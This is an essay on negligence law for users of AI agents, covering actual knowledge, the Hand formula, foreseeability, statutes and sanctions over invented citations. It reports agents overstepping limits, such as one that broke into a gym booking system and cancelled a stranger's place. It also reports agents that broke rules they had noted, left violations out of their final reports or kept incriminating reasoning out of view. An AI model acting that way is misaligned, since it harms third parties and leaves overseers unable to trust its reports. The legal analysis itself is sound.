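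Suppose a developer's terms of use include a warning that an agent may take unauthorised actions, and a user clicks "I agree" without reading them. Contract law may hold her to the terms anyway, but that does not prove she knew what they contained. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), where the deadline for suing over a pension plan depended on when an employee had "actual knowledge" of certain facts. Intel had sent him documents containing those facts, but he could not remember reading them. The Court held that receiving the documents did not necessarily give him actual knowledge, though evidence such as electronic records of him viewing them could help to prove it.

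The case interpreted one statute, but its reasoning applies well to users of AI agents. An unread warning is weak evidence of actual knowledge, so the victim would have to argue that a reasonable user would have read it. The strength of that argument depends on what the warning said and where it appeared. A line under the text box saying that AI can make mistakes conveys only common knowledge. A warning that the agent may make payments she has not approved, shown when the user connects her bank account, is specific and hard to miss. If she has to click it to continue, the developer will probably have a record of the click.

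Reassuring advertising, by contrast, weakens the case that a user *should* have known of the danger. According to Transformer, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A consumer who believes that an agent is safe because its maker says so is not obviously unreasonable, particularly if the maker put its warnings in a long technical document. Advertising does much less to help a user who did know of the danger, such as Bird, who knew that his agent had manipulated the booking system.

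A passage in the GPT-5.6 Sol system card would help some defendants. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security, quotes OpenAI as describing a class of serious misbehaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", including deleting data from cloud storage without approval. This would be strong evidence for a consumer who says she did not expect such behaviour, because it comes from the developer. It would hurt a firm whose security team had read it, because the team could no longer claim to be surprised.

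### Consumers and firms

In a negligence case, courts compare the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position, and they take account of any special knowledge the defendant has. A consumer who books restaurants through an agent does not have to read system cards or academic benchmarks. She probably should notice a widely reported incident involving the product she uses, and she must certainly pay attention to her own agent's messages.

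*AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes Bird as an employee of an Australian AI company. A court might expect him to know more than most gym members about how agents fail, although his job may not have been technical. The agent's message about the first booking would be better evidence of what he knew than his job.

A firm with a compliance department will find it much harder to plead ignorance. Its staff can read the contract and the system card, question the supplier and run tests before the agent does real work. US agency law also usually treats a firm as knowing what its employees learn if the information matters to their duties. If a haulage company's IT manager knows that its AI agent writes illegal rotas, the company probably cannot claim ignorance by showing that its directors didn't know.

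The developer's documents may not be enough to tell a user whether an agent will obey the law. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would obey the regulation. Small changes in the prompt's wording also affected compliance. Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time when the regulation simply required one, but only 34% of the time when the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. They conclude that choosing a model is "itself a governance decision". A firm that uses an agent for regulated work would therefore learn most from testing it on that work, and if the test found violations, the results would show that the firm knew the agent might break the law.

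O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could make it easier for users to know whether an agent may break the law by requiring developers to disclose which laws, if any, they instruct their agents to follow, and any evaluations of how reliably the agents do so. A small business would have less excuse for not knowing if these disclosures were short and prominent, but little would change for users without a compliance department if developers put them deep in a long system card.

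### Settings, prompts and logs

Lawyers often have to reconstruct what an employer knew about a bad employee from memories and a few emails. With an AI agent, they may have a timestamped record of every instruction and action.

A user's settings can be evidence of what she knew. If she turned off the requirement that she approve payments, the victim can argue that she knew approval was a safeguard and chose to do without it. The argument is weaker if the developer shipped the agent with approvals already off. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the rest. This is only a correlation, since the agents chose when to ask, but it would help a victim argue that turning off the agent's questions was a bad idea.

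Prompts show what the user wanted and sometimes what she expected. "Book me a class" suggests nothing unlawful, while "Get me in, I don't care how" suggests that she had thought about improper methods and accepted them. Many prompts fall between these, such as "don't stop until it's fully done", which Lee and colleagues included in runs where they told agents to persist. Many managers would write that without a second thought. The program also sent reminders to agents that stopped early, but half of the additional violations came before any reminder. A user who had read that study would know that the phrase carries a risk, but from anyone else it is probably just a sign of impatience.

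Earlier incidents are the best evidence, provided that the user learned of them in time. A log can prove that the agent reported an unlawful act, but not that anyone read the report. A reply from the user shows that he read it. Bird's request to undo the cancellation shows that he had understood the agent's message, but he sent it after the other customer had lost the place, so it cannot show what he knew when he asked to move up the queue. Neither can the agent's apology, "sorry about that", in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. Both would be important evidence if he had sent the agent back to the same website the following week.

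Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. In Okamoto and colleagues' tests, the agents' stated reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96% of more than 6,000 violations. Lee and colleagues examined a sample of 98 violations by persistent agents, and in 87 of them the agent had written down the rule before breaking it. These records are evidence of what information the agent was working with, not of what the user knew, since the user may not have been watching at the time. A jury might still find them damning. Lee and colleagues also found that agents' final reports often did not disclose the violation, so a user who read only the report could honestly have believed that the agent had broken no rules.

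Mukherjee and Chang would make more use of such records. They propose that courts examine how an agent operated, using its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. They want to trace the agent's conduct back to the human choices that shaped it. This could work well where the log links that conduct to something the user did, such as removing a spending limit. Without such a link, courts risk treating the user as having foreseen whatever the agent predicted, including things she had no way of knowing.

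OpenAI may hold relevant records even if a user has deleted hers, because it reports that when outside customers use Astra, it monitors all of the agent's tool use for misbehaviour. And US litigants can demand documents from companies that are not parties to the case. A record with nothing incriminating in it would not settle the matter, though, because OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

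## When is it negligent to use an agent known to be unreliable?

To show negligence, the cyclist has to prove more than what the manager knew, because a person can know that a tool is dangerous and still use it carefully. The court also has to decide whether the haulage firm owed the cyclist a duty of care and, if so, whether a careful firm would have acted differently.

### Physical harm and financial loss

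Duty is easy to establish when the harm is physical. The general duty of care in section 7 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* covers damage to property as well as injury. Courts can exempt a whole class of cases for reasons of principle or policy, but there is no obvious reason to exempt people who use AI. The firm that put an exhausted driver on the road owed the cyclist the same duty whether a person or a program wrote the rota. *AI Tort Liability* (MacKenzie, 2025), a retired judge's short defence of existing law, likewise argues that developers, businesses that use AI and individual end users all owe a duty of care.

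Agents work mostly on computers, though, and the harm they cause is often a loss of money. US negligence law gives strangers little protection against that. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report for a client, and a lender who relied on it lost money. New York's highest court held that the accountants owed the lender no duty of care, because the two had no contract or other special relationship. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the US Supreme Court denied compensation to the people who had hired the boat and could not use it. But people can recover financial losses that result from an injury to them or damage to their own property, so the cyclist can claim her lost wages.

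Ramakrishnan applies these rules to a case in which a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable and the agent defrauds a stranger to do so. The victim has no negligence claim against the developer, even if the developer was careless. He compares the developer to a stock trader who also trains parrots. If a parrot escapes and says plausible things about the market, a listener who loses money by acting on them cannot sue the trader, however foreseeable the loss was. The same rule protects the user. It would also defeat most claims over the gym booking, including any by the software company for the cost of investigating the intrusion. As Ramakrishnan notes, tort law offers no redress when an agent repeatedly enters a database without damaging it. In the hospital version, there is a duty of care because the stranger's illness worsens.

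A user can still be liable for financial loss on other grounds, such as a contract with the victim, a statute, or an intention to defraud. One recent case suggests that negligence may sometimes cover such loss too. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely financial, but the majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan cites the case in support of a duty on developers, but it fits a knowing user at least as well, because the bank gave work to someone it had not made dishonest and ignored the warning signs. However, the case concerns one state's law on employees, and a court would have to extend it to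 software.

### Would Ramakrishnan's reforms reach users?

Ramakrishnan calls these gaps "remedial black holes" and would close them by widening the developer's duty. Developers would have to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, such as fraud or false imprisonment. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing financial loss. He also thinks a duty to avoid enabling fraud would be too broad, because a programming teacher could be sued whenever a former pupil turned to online crime.

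He wrote this proposal for developers, and much of his case for it does not apply to users. Unlike many developers, users have not promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and they did not create the agent or its disposition to do wrong. He suggests that more limited duties "might perhaps" cover others in the supply chain, but his examples are a testing firm, a supplier of training data and a cloud-computing company. He thinks some of these should perhaps be liable only for gross negligence or recklessness.

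His remarks about the teacher offer more support for a duty on users. He accepts that she should perhaps be open to a claim if she had "very strong and particularized reason" to expect the fraud. A user whose agent has already defrauded one customer has such a reason. A court that accepted the proposal for developers could therefore extend it to users who keep using an agent after learning that it has committed a serious wrong, without imposing a duty on everyone who uses AI.

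Ramakrishnan's other proposal, the malfunction doctrine, would let a victim reach the jury by showing that a model behaved much like a criminal or violated a clear expectation of safety. He adapts it from a product-liability rule and from *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that does not normally happen without it. This proposal also concerns developers, and it would be hard to justify for users because an agent's fraud suggests that something went wrong in its training or testing but is poor evidence that the user was careless. One of his reasons for the doctrine is that victims may struggle to find independent experts, because so many have worked for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models. The cyclist would have to prove the haulage firm's breach in the ordinary way, but she has less need of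 such experts because a jury can mostly understand the firm's emails, settings and logs.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose and sank while nobody was aboard to look after it. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless to omit a precaution when its burden B is less than the probability of the harm P times the size of the loss L:

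B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely. The useful comparison is therefore between what a precaution costs and how much expected harm it prevents.

Suppose the haulage firm also has an agent plan its routes. Once in 10,000 routes, the agent unlawfully sends an overweight lorry across a bridge with a weight limit and causes $40,000 of damage, so the expected harm is $4 per route. The firm could have a dispatcher confirm each route at a cost of $1, which would prevent 75% of these accidents.

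| | One unlawful route in 10,000 | One in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per route | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| Harm the confirmation prevents | $3.00 | $0.30 |
| Cost of the confirmation | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Is it negligent to omit it? | Yes | No |

The firm knows in both cases that its agent will sometimes break the law, but it is negligent in only one. With these figures, the result changes when one route in 30,000 is unlawful, the rate at which each confirmation prevents an average of $1 of harm.

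Even a firm with the safer agent should look for a cheaper precaution that might pass the test. If only one route in 20 goes near a restricted bridge, the dispatcher can confirm only those routes. The average cost then falls to five cents per route while the harm prevented stays at 30 cents, so it would be negligent to have no confirmation at all. The victim's lawyer would look for a precaution like this, which targets the few tasks where a mistake is expensive.

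The probability also has to reflect what the firm has learned. Suppose the firm reasonably believed the rate was one in 100,000, then caught three unlawful routes among its first 1,000. At the observed rate, the expected harm would be $120 per route, and the $1 confirmation would prevent $90 of it. Three incidents are too few to establish the true rate, but they are enough to show that the original estimate was far too low.

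Juries rarely do this arithmetic, because a judge usually asks them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and almost nobody has reliable figures for how often a given agent breaks the law in ordinary work. The formula is still a good guide to which facts matter. An honest account of the burden includes the staff time and delay that a confirmation causes, but a court would be unlikely to count the money that the firm saves by running overweight lorries.

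### Should the firm use the agent at all?

At a rate of one unlawful route in 10,000, the confirmation step still leaves $1 of expected harm per route. Whether a firm acts reasonably in running that risk depends on what it would do instead.

Suppose a human planner would cost $5 more per route and would never make this mistake. Hiring one would mean spending $5 to avoid $1 of expected harm and a $1 confirmation, so using the agent is reasonable. Now suppose one of the bridges carries commuters, and its collapse would cause $4 million of harm. Even if confirmation prevents three-quarters of the accidents, the expected harm is $100 for each route over that bridge. It would be careless to let the agent plan those routes just to save $5, however conscientiously the dispatcher confirmed them.

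Courts in negligence cases are much more comfortable judging how a defendant carried out an activity than whether the defendant should have given it up, a question they seldom ask. A sensible lawyer would therefore argue that the firm should have given the dangerous routes to a person, rather than that it should have avoided AI.

Comparing AI with people can be difficult, but this matters less in judging a user than in judging the AI, because the firm can compare the agent with the planners and programs it could actually have used. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would judge an AI against the combined injury rate for people and AI. Ramakrishnan raises two serious objections to such a rule. He argues that if most competent doctors use the same diagnostic model, comparing the model with their error rate largely means comparing it with itself. He also doubts that anyone could find the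 right comparison for a general-purpose household assistant that burns down the house.

A careful user will still cause some harm. Over 40,000 routes, the agent would damage about four bridges without the confirmation and one with it. The owner of that one bridge would recover nothing in negligence from a firm that had taken every reasonable precaution. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. It is inadequate if the aim is to compensate every victim, but negligence law has never had that aim. A person injured by a careful human driver also recovers nothing in negligence from the driver.

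### Precautions a court could expect

What counts as reasonable care will vary with the task, but a victim's lawyer would probably ask about five precautions:

- Choice of agent: whether the user compared the available agents and tested this one on the work it would do.
- Narrow permissions: whether the agent had access only to the accounts, data and money that the task required.
- Confirmation: whether a person had to approve payments, deletions, messages to strangers and other acts that are hard to undo.
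- Monitoring: whether anyone looked at what the agent did, as opposed to what it reported.
- Stopping: whether the user suspended or restricted the agent after a warning sign.

MacKenzie gives a similar list for businesses and public bodies that use AI. They can be negligent by choosing a system unfit for the task, failing to train staff on its limitations, or relying on it for high-stakes decisions despite known problems with its accuracy. He thinks individuals can be negligent too, for instance if they ignore warnings and use AI for work that needs professional judgment.

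Permissions are often the best of these precautions because they do not depend on anyone's attention. The haulage firm's manager read every rota and still missed an illegal shift. An ordinary scheduling rule, outside the agent's control, could have added up the hours and rejected any shift over the limit. The cyclist's lawyer would have a much better argument that the firm should have added this rule, which takes a few lines of code and would have caught the mistake every time, than that a busy manager should have concentrated harder.

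Proving that other hauliers do the same would not be enough to defend the firm. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather reports broadcast by radio. Few tug owners supplied working radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but it is a weak defence when firms have all adopted agents quickly and with little supervision.

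The right precautions also depend on how the user and the agent work together. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) distinguishes cases in which an agent drifts by itself, cases in which the user employs it purely as a tool, and cases in which the two plan together. A user who has discussed each step of a plan with the agent has had several chances to object to an unlawful step. If the agent drifts during a long task left running overnight, the better criticism is that the user gave it too much access beforehand.

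### Users who cannot see inside the system

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, doubted that users could exercise much useful care. He was writing about programs that advise a person, such as a diagnostic tool for doctors, and he gave four reasons:

- Such tools look for patterns that people cannot recognise, so a user often cannot tell a mistake from an insight.
- People have limited attention and react slowly, which makes them poor supervisors of machines.
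- AI brings security weaknesses into decisions that did not previously involve software.
- Its errors may fall unevenly on different groups, and statistical unfairness is hard to handle in a system built around individual fault.

The first reason is the most damaging to a negligence claim. Selbst observes that no theory of negligence imposes liability on someone who could not have prevented the harm by taking more care. Under the Hand formula too, a doctor who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones is not careless for failing to check them, because checking would prevent no harm. Selbst feared that victims would regularly lose because errors would stop being the operator's fault and become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology". He also did not want to leave everything to product liability, because a professional could then escape her duty of care by buying a more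 sophisticated computer.

His argument is weaker for agents that break the law than for tools that make predictions. A doctor may have no independent way to tell whether a diagnosis is right, but the manager can compare a rota with the legal limit on hours without understanding the model that produced it. Some laws are much vaguer, and an agent that writes advertisements could mislead customers in ways only a specialist would notice. But many serious unlawful acts, such as taking money without permission, are easy to recognise once someone looks.

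A user can also restrict a system that she cannot inspect. A $200 spending limit works no matter why the agent tries to spend more. Restrictions partly address the security concern too. A stranger who hides malicious instructions in a web page may take over an agent that reads it, but gains little if the agent cannot access the user's bank account.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, argues that a harm should not count as unforeseeable merely because the agent caused it in a novel or obscure way. This would help victims in cases where the user knew the general danger but could not have predicted the details.

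Limited human attention is still a problem, and agents have made it worse. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that monitoring might not work for agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and whose speed and scale no person can match. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, observes that regulators have instinctively responded to opaque AI by requiring a person to oversee it. If that person has to approve 400 actions a day, she will probably stop reading them. A court that treated having a human reviewer as proof of care would reward firms for a precaution that does very little. It should ask what share of mistakes the reviewer could realistically catch, which is the 75% in the bridge example.

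Selbst wanted legislation to make AI more interpretable and transparent, and some has since passed. Ramakrishnan notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety protocols, though these cover disasters and serious crimes, and a haulage firm would learn nothing from them about overlong shifts. Contracts can also hinder victims. Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, argues that contractual limits on liability distance the makers of AI from the harm it causes and help obscure where a problem began.

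### When a statute sets the standard

Sometimes a legislature or regulator has already decided what reasonable care requires. Under the US doctrine of negligence *per se*, someone who violates a safety law breaches the duty of care if the law was designed to prevent the kind of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim. Some states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence.

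This could greatly strengthen the cyclist's case. US federal rules forbid a trucking company to permit or require a driver to exceed the limits on driving hours. Because the duty falls on the company, the cyclist could argue that the firm itself broke the law by letting the driver work an illegal shift. She would not need to prove that software can break the law, but she would still have to show that exhaustion caused the crash. The firm could reply that it had made reasonable efforts to comply, which the *Restatement* accepts as an excuse, so the quality of the manager's checks would matter again. The firm would still be worse off than if the cyclist had to prove carelessness, because it would have to justify its own conduct.

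The doctrine is much less useful when the relevant law requires intent. A user who did not mean to enter someone else's computer has probably not violated a statute that prohibits doing so intentionally, even if his agent did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for professional users of AI, whom it calls deployers. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include certain systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep logs for at least six months. They must also report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities, and tell workers if they use such a system in the workplace. As a private user, Bird would have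 had none of these duties.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most of the listed uses, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page. The amending regulation also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the ban is due to start on 2 December 2026 and covers using such systems as well as putting them on the market.

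Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not itself give victims a right to damages, but national law might. In Germany, for example, a person who violates a statute that protects others is liable for the resulting harm, though it is unsettled whether Article 26 is such a statute. Article 26 could also influence courts outside the EU. A company that keeps logs and trains its supervisors in Frankfurt would have trouble arguing to an American jury that the same precautions were impractical in Ohio.

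### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have dealt with many people who relied on AI output they should have checked. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 after filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. The judge found bad faith, based partly on "conscious avoidance" and partly on misleading statements the lawyers made afterwards. A user who does nothing more than ask an agent whether its own conduct was lawful is relying on the same sort of check.

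The largest US penalty on record by October 2026 was about 22 times as high. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a dispute over a family winery in Oregon, three briefs contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* quotes the judge as calling the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume". Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction*, which reviews the court's orders of December 2025 and March 2026, puts the total at $110,204.38, a $15,500 fine plus $94,704.38 for the other side's legal fees. The judge also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims.

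The judge ordered the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, to pay most of that sum, even though the unrebutted evidence suggested that his client had probably used the AI. The local lawyer, Timothy Murphy, had not written or signed the briefs, but he still owed $14,205.66 because local court rules required him to participate meaningfully in the case and he had chosen to exercise no oversight. The judge explained that he went beyond a fixed fine for each invented citation because lawyers who knew the amount might decide that the time a chatbot saved them was worth the fines.

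Judges have become less willing to accept ignorance as an excuse. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse" (AFP, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). In Canada, a lawyer who had used invented citations had to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs. An expert described this as the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal (Law Times, *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

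These decisions are not negligence judgments. Courts have special powers over the lawyers who appear before them and can sanction them without finding that anyone suffered a compensable loss. Lawyers who sign a brief also promise that they have made reasonable inquiries into what it says. According to Vaquill AI, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held in June 2026 that the violation occurs when a lawyer signs and files the brief, so it generally does not matter whether a person or an AI invented a case cited in it.

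A manager who clicks "approve" on an illegal rota without reading it has done much the same as a lawyer who signs an unread brief, and she would have as little success in blaming the software. If the agent publishes its rotas without asking anyone, the cyclist has to persuade the court that a careful firm would have required approval.

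## Must the user have foreseen the particular unlawful act?

Even if the cyclist persuades the court that a careful firm would have required someone to approve each rota, the haulage firm would argue that it cannot be liable for an act it could not have predicted. It knew that its agent sometimes gave drivers too many hours, but this time the agent had entered one driver in the records twice, under slightly different spellings, so that neither entry exceeded the legal limit. Nobody at the firm had imagined that it might do this.

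US courts ask whether a reasonable person in the user's position would have foreseen the general kind of harm that occurred, not whether the user foresaw the particular act. It is hard to decide how broadly to define that kind of harm.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

In most states, foreseeability matters at three points in a negligence case.

| Element | The question | Who usually decides | What it asks of a user |
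|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did conduct like this put people like the victim in foreseeable danger? | Judge | Did she have to take care towards this stranger at all? |
| Breach | Would a reasonable person have foreseen enough danger to take a precaution? | Jury | What did she know, or should she have known, when she set the task? |
| Proximate cause | Was the harm of the same general kind as the danger? | Jury | Is this the sort of harm that the missing precaution guards against? |

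Courts have argued about the place of foreseeability in duty since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard accidentally knocked down a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, standing some distance away. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. William Andrews, dissenting, thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone and would have treated foreseeability as part of proximate cause.

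According to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, by Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge, courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty, as the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recommends, but those in most states still do. Most courts that consider it look closely at the particular injury, and only a handful ask whether the conduct created some general category of risk. This matters to users because a judge who finds no duty ends the case before a jury has seen the prompts and logs. The haulage firm could ask a New York judge to rule that nobody could have foreseen an agent inventing a second driver, but in Arizona it would have to convince the jury of that.

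When jurors consider breach, they have to put themselves in the user's position before anything went wrong. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they put other people in the same danger. In the same way, two firms that let the same agent write rotas without any checks are equally careless, even if one firm's tired driver only scrapes a gatepost. Jurors will find it hard to ignore hindsight after hearing days of evidence about how the agent caused the harm.

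To decide proximate cause, the jury starts from the harm that happened. The *Restatement* gives the example of a hunter who hands his loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The hunter was careless, but he is not liable for the broken toe, because the danger that made his conduct careless was that the gun would go off.

### The flaming rat

In *United Novelty v. Daniels* (Mississippi Supreme Court, 1949), the classic case on strange accidents, a young man was cleaning a company's coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran out of one of the machines with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The company argued that nobody could have foreseen a flaming rat. It lost because anyone could have foreseen that gasoline near a flame might explode, and how the flame reached the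 gasoline made no difference. Rane (2024) applies the case to AI in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*.

Abungu cites *In re Guardian Casualty* (1938), a New York case in which a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone. The stone fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

Two British cases show that the outcome can depend on how the court describes the danger. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that Post Office workers had left open and unattended, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from the lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, a cover fell into a vat of molten liquid at a factory, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker. The Court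 of Appeal rejected his claim. It accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated an eruption from a chemical reaction as a different danger. If the judges had described the danger as burns from hot liquid, he would probably have won.

Lawyers will have the same argument about AI agents. The victim's lawyer will say the user could have foreseen that the agent might use unlawful means to reach its goal, and the user's lawyer will say nobody could have foreseen it hacking a booking system. Whether a harm is foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Almost no harm is foreseeable in every detail, but if it were enough to foresee that the agent "might do something harmful," a careless user would be liable for nearly anything her agent did.

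A sensible way to choose the description is to ask what a careful person would have done about the danger. A careful employer would have kept gasoline away from the heater, which would have prevented the explosion whether a rat, a rag or a spill carried the flame. The employer therefore did not need to foresee the rat. Similarly, a user who gives her agent no access to other people's records doesn't need to predict which software flaw it would have used to change them.

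The details do matter if they would have defeated the precaution. Suppose the cyclist's lawyer argues only that the haulage firm should have had software add up each driver's hours. That software would not have detected the invented second driver, so the firm's carelessness in not using it made no difference and her claim would fail. She has a better claim if she argues that the firm should have required a person to approve the rota, since that person might well have noticed two nearly identical names on the same day. Her best argument may be that the agent should never have had permission to create driver records, because without that permission it could not have invented the second driver.

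### What was foreseeable at the gym?

Journalists also described the gym booking at different levels of generality. Jungco (2026), in *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API* (an API is the interface through which programs send each other requests), presented it as exposing "new risks". Tidy reported that people saw it as the "latest example" of agents going to any lengths to finish a job. Both descriptions are fair, because agents had broken rules to complete tasks before, but cancelling a stranger's place in the queue for a gym class was new.

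If Bird's account is true, what he could have foreseen depends on both the description and the date.

| Description of the danger | Before his first request | Before his second request |
|---|---|---|
| It will cancel a stranger's entry because the software doesn't check who may cancel | No | No |
| It will improperly take another customer's place | Probably not | Probably |
| It will break the gym's rules to get what he wants | Arguably | Yes, because it already had |
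| It will do something harmful | Yes | Yes |

The most useful description of the risk is that the agent might improperly take another customer's place, because Bird could have guarded against that with one sentence telling the agent to leave other people's bookings alone. He had little reason to write that sentence before his first request, but he had good reason before his second, which could succeed only if somebody ahead of him left the queue.

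His lawyer would reply that cancelling a stranger's place is a different sort of act from booking a class too early, because it hurts a particular person. Bird might also have expected the agent to watch for cancellations or ask the gym for help. A jury could accept that. Saying only that the agent went further than he imagined, as Tidy reports, would be a weaker defence, because the standard is what a reasonable person would have imagined after reading the agent's first message.

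Suppose the customer who lost her place went for a run instead, and a car hit her. The cancellation is a cause of her injury in the everyday sense, because without it she would not have been on that road. But Bird would not be liable for the injury, even if he had been careless, because protecting people from traffic is not a reason to tell an agent to leave their bookings alone. A Pennsylvania court reasoned similarly in *Berry v. Sugar Notch* (1899), where a tree fell on a speeding tram. The tram would have been somewhere else if it had kept to the speed limit, but its speed did not make the tree fall.

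In the hospital version, cancelling surgery is dangerous because it delays treatment, so the patient's worsening illness is well within that danger. A jury might also be more willing to find that harm foreseeable. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, cites experiments in which people judged an outcome more foreseeable when the victim was vulnerable, such as a child or a disabled person.

### Is unpredictability a defence?

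Several scholars have considered whether a defendant can escape liability because AI agents are unpredictable, and they would place liability on different people.

Krook, who writes mainly about UK law, thinks it is currently hard to hold users negligent because agents are unpredictable. An agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and the user cannot foresee them all, though she can foresee the steps her task obviously requires. If she tells an agent to send an email, she can expect it to write the text and press send, so she might be responsible if the email defames someone. Krook expects negligence to apply to more users as the dangers of agents become common knowledge.

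Much of that change had already happened by late 2026, when few users could claim surprise that an agent had broken rules to finish a task. A user could more plausibly say she didn't expect a scheduling program to commit fraud, if nothing in its record or in published tests suggested that it would.

Krook would make users strictly criminally liable for common-knowledge risks, without requiring negligence, and would apply the same rule to people whom agents hire to carry out physical tasks. He would also create offences for knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards, and make developers strictly liable for risks to society as a whole. Under his rule for users, a court would still have to decide how generally to describe the risk when asking whether it was common knowledge. By late 2026 it was common knowledge that agents sometimes break rules, but not that they cancel strangers' gym bookings.

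In her 2024 paper, Rane treats unpredictability itself as the foreseeable danger. She argues that if people know a kind of AI model behaves erratically, it should not matter which "flaming rat disaster" eventually results. She supports this with *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English case about a man who built a haystack near his neighbour's property. The neighbour warned him repeatedly that it could catch fire, but he said he would chance it. When it burned down the neighbour's property, he argued that he had not been intelligent enough to see the danger. The court held him to the standard of a reasonable person, and he had to pay.

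This is a good answer to a user who says that everyone knows these agents are unpredictable, because she has just admitted that she knew of the danger. But "erratic behaviour" is nearly as vague as "something harmful", and a user can't work out from it what to do. Rane deals with this by asking only that people take reasonable precautions when they deploy such a model, or not deploy it if precautions are not enough. Rane would hold a model's "human handlers" responsible, and that phrase is broad enough to cover both developers and users.

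Rane is much more lenient toward ordinary users in her later article, *The Foreseeability Paradox*. She argues that an AI's creators, not consumers, should be responsible for foreseeing what it will do. People predict each other's behaviour by imagining what they would do in the other person's place, and they instinctively do the same with a machine that talks like a person. This fails because the machine makes mistakes that a person would not. In Rane's example, Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a vending machine as an experiment, and Claude stocked it with tungsten cubes. Developers can test for such behaviour, but they have little incentive to look for it or to publish what they find.

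A shopkeeper who uses an agent to order stock needs to foresee only that it might buy things nobody wants. He doesn't need to foresee the particular purchase, such as the tungsten cubes, which no customer could have predicted. A limit on unusual orders would protect him whether the agent bought tungsten or 900 tins of soup.

Rane also relies on *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in, and she says the jury was unconvinced. In August 2025 the jury did hold Tesla liable, but it put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, so the verdict was less favourable to users than her account suggests.

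The two articles are easier to reconcile than they look, because Rane says that responsibility should depend on whether each person behaved responsibly given what they knew of the system's tendencies. A consumer who knows nothing is then excused, but one who has watched her agent break the rules is not. Rane proposes a series of questions for courts, mostly about the developer:

- Did the developer test the model for flaws that AI researchers already know about?
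- Did the tests cover a representative sample of the ways people use it?
- Did anyone suppress examples of bad behaviour?
- Who supplied the test data, and can outsiders see it?
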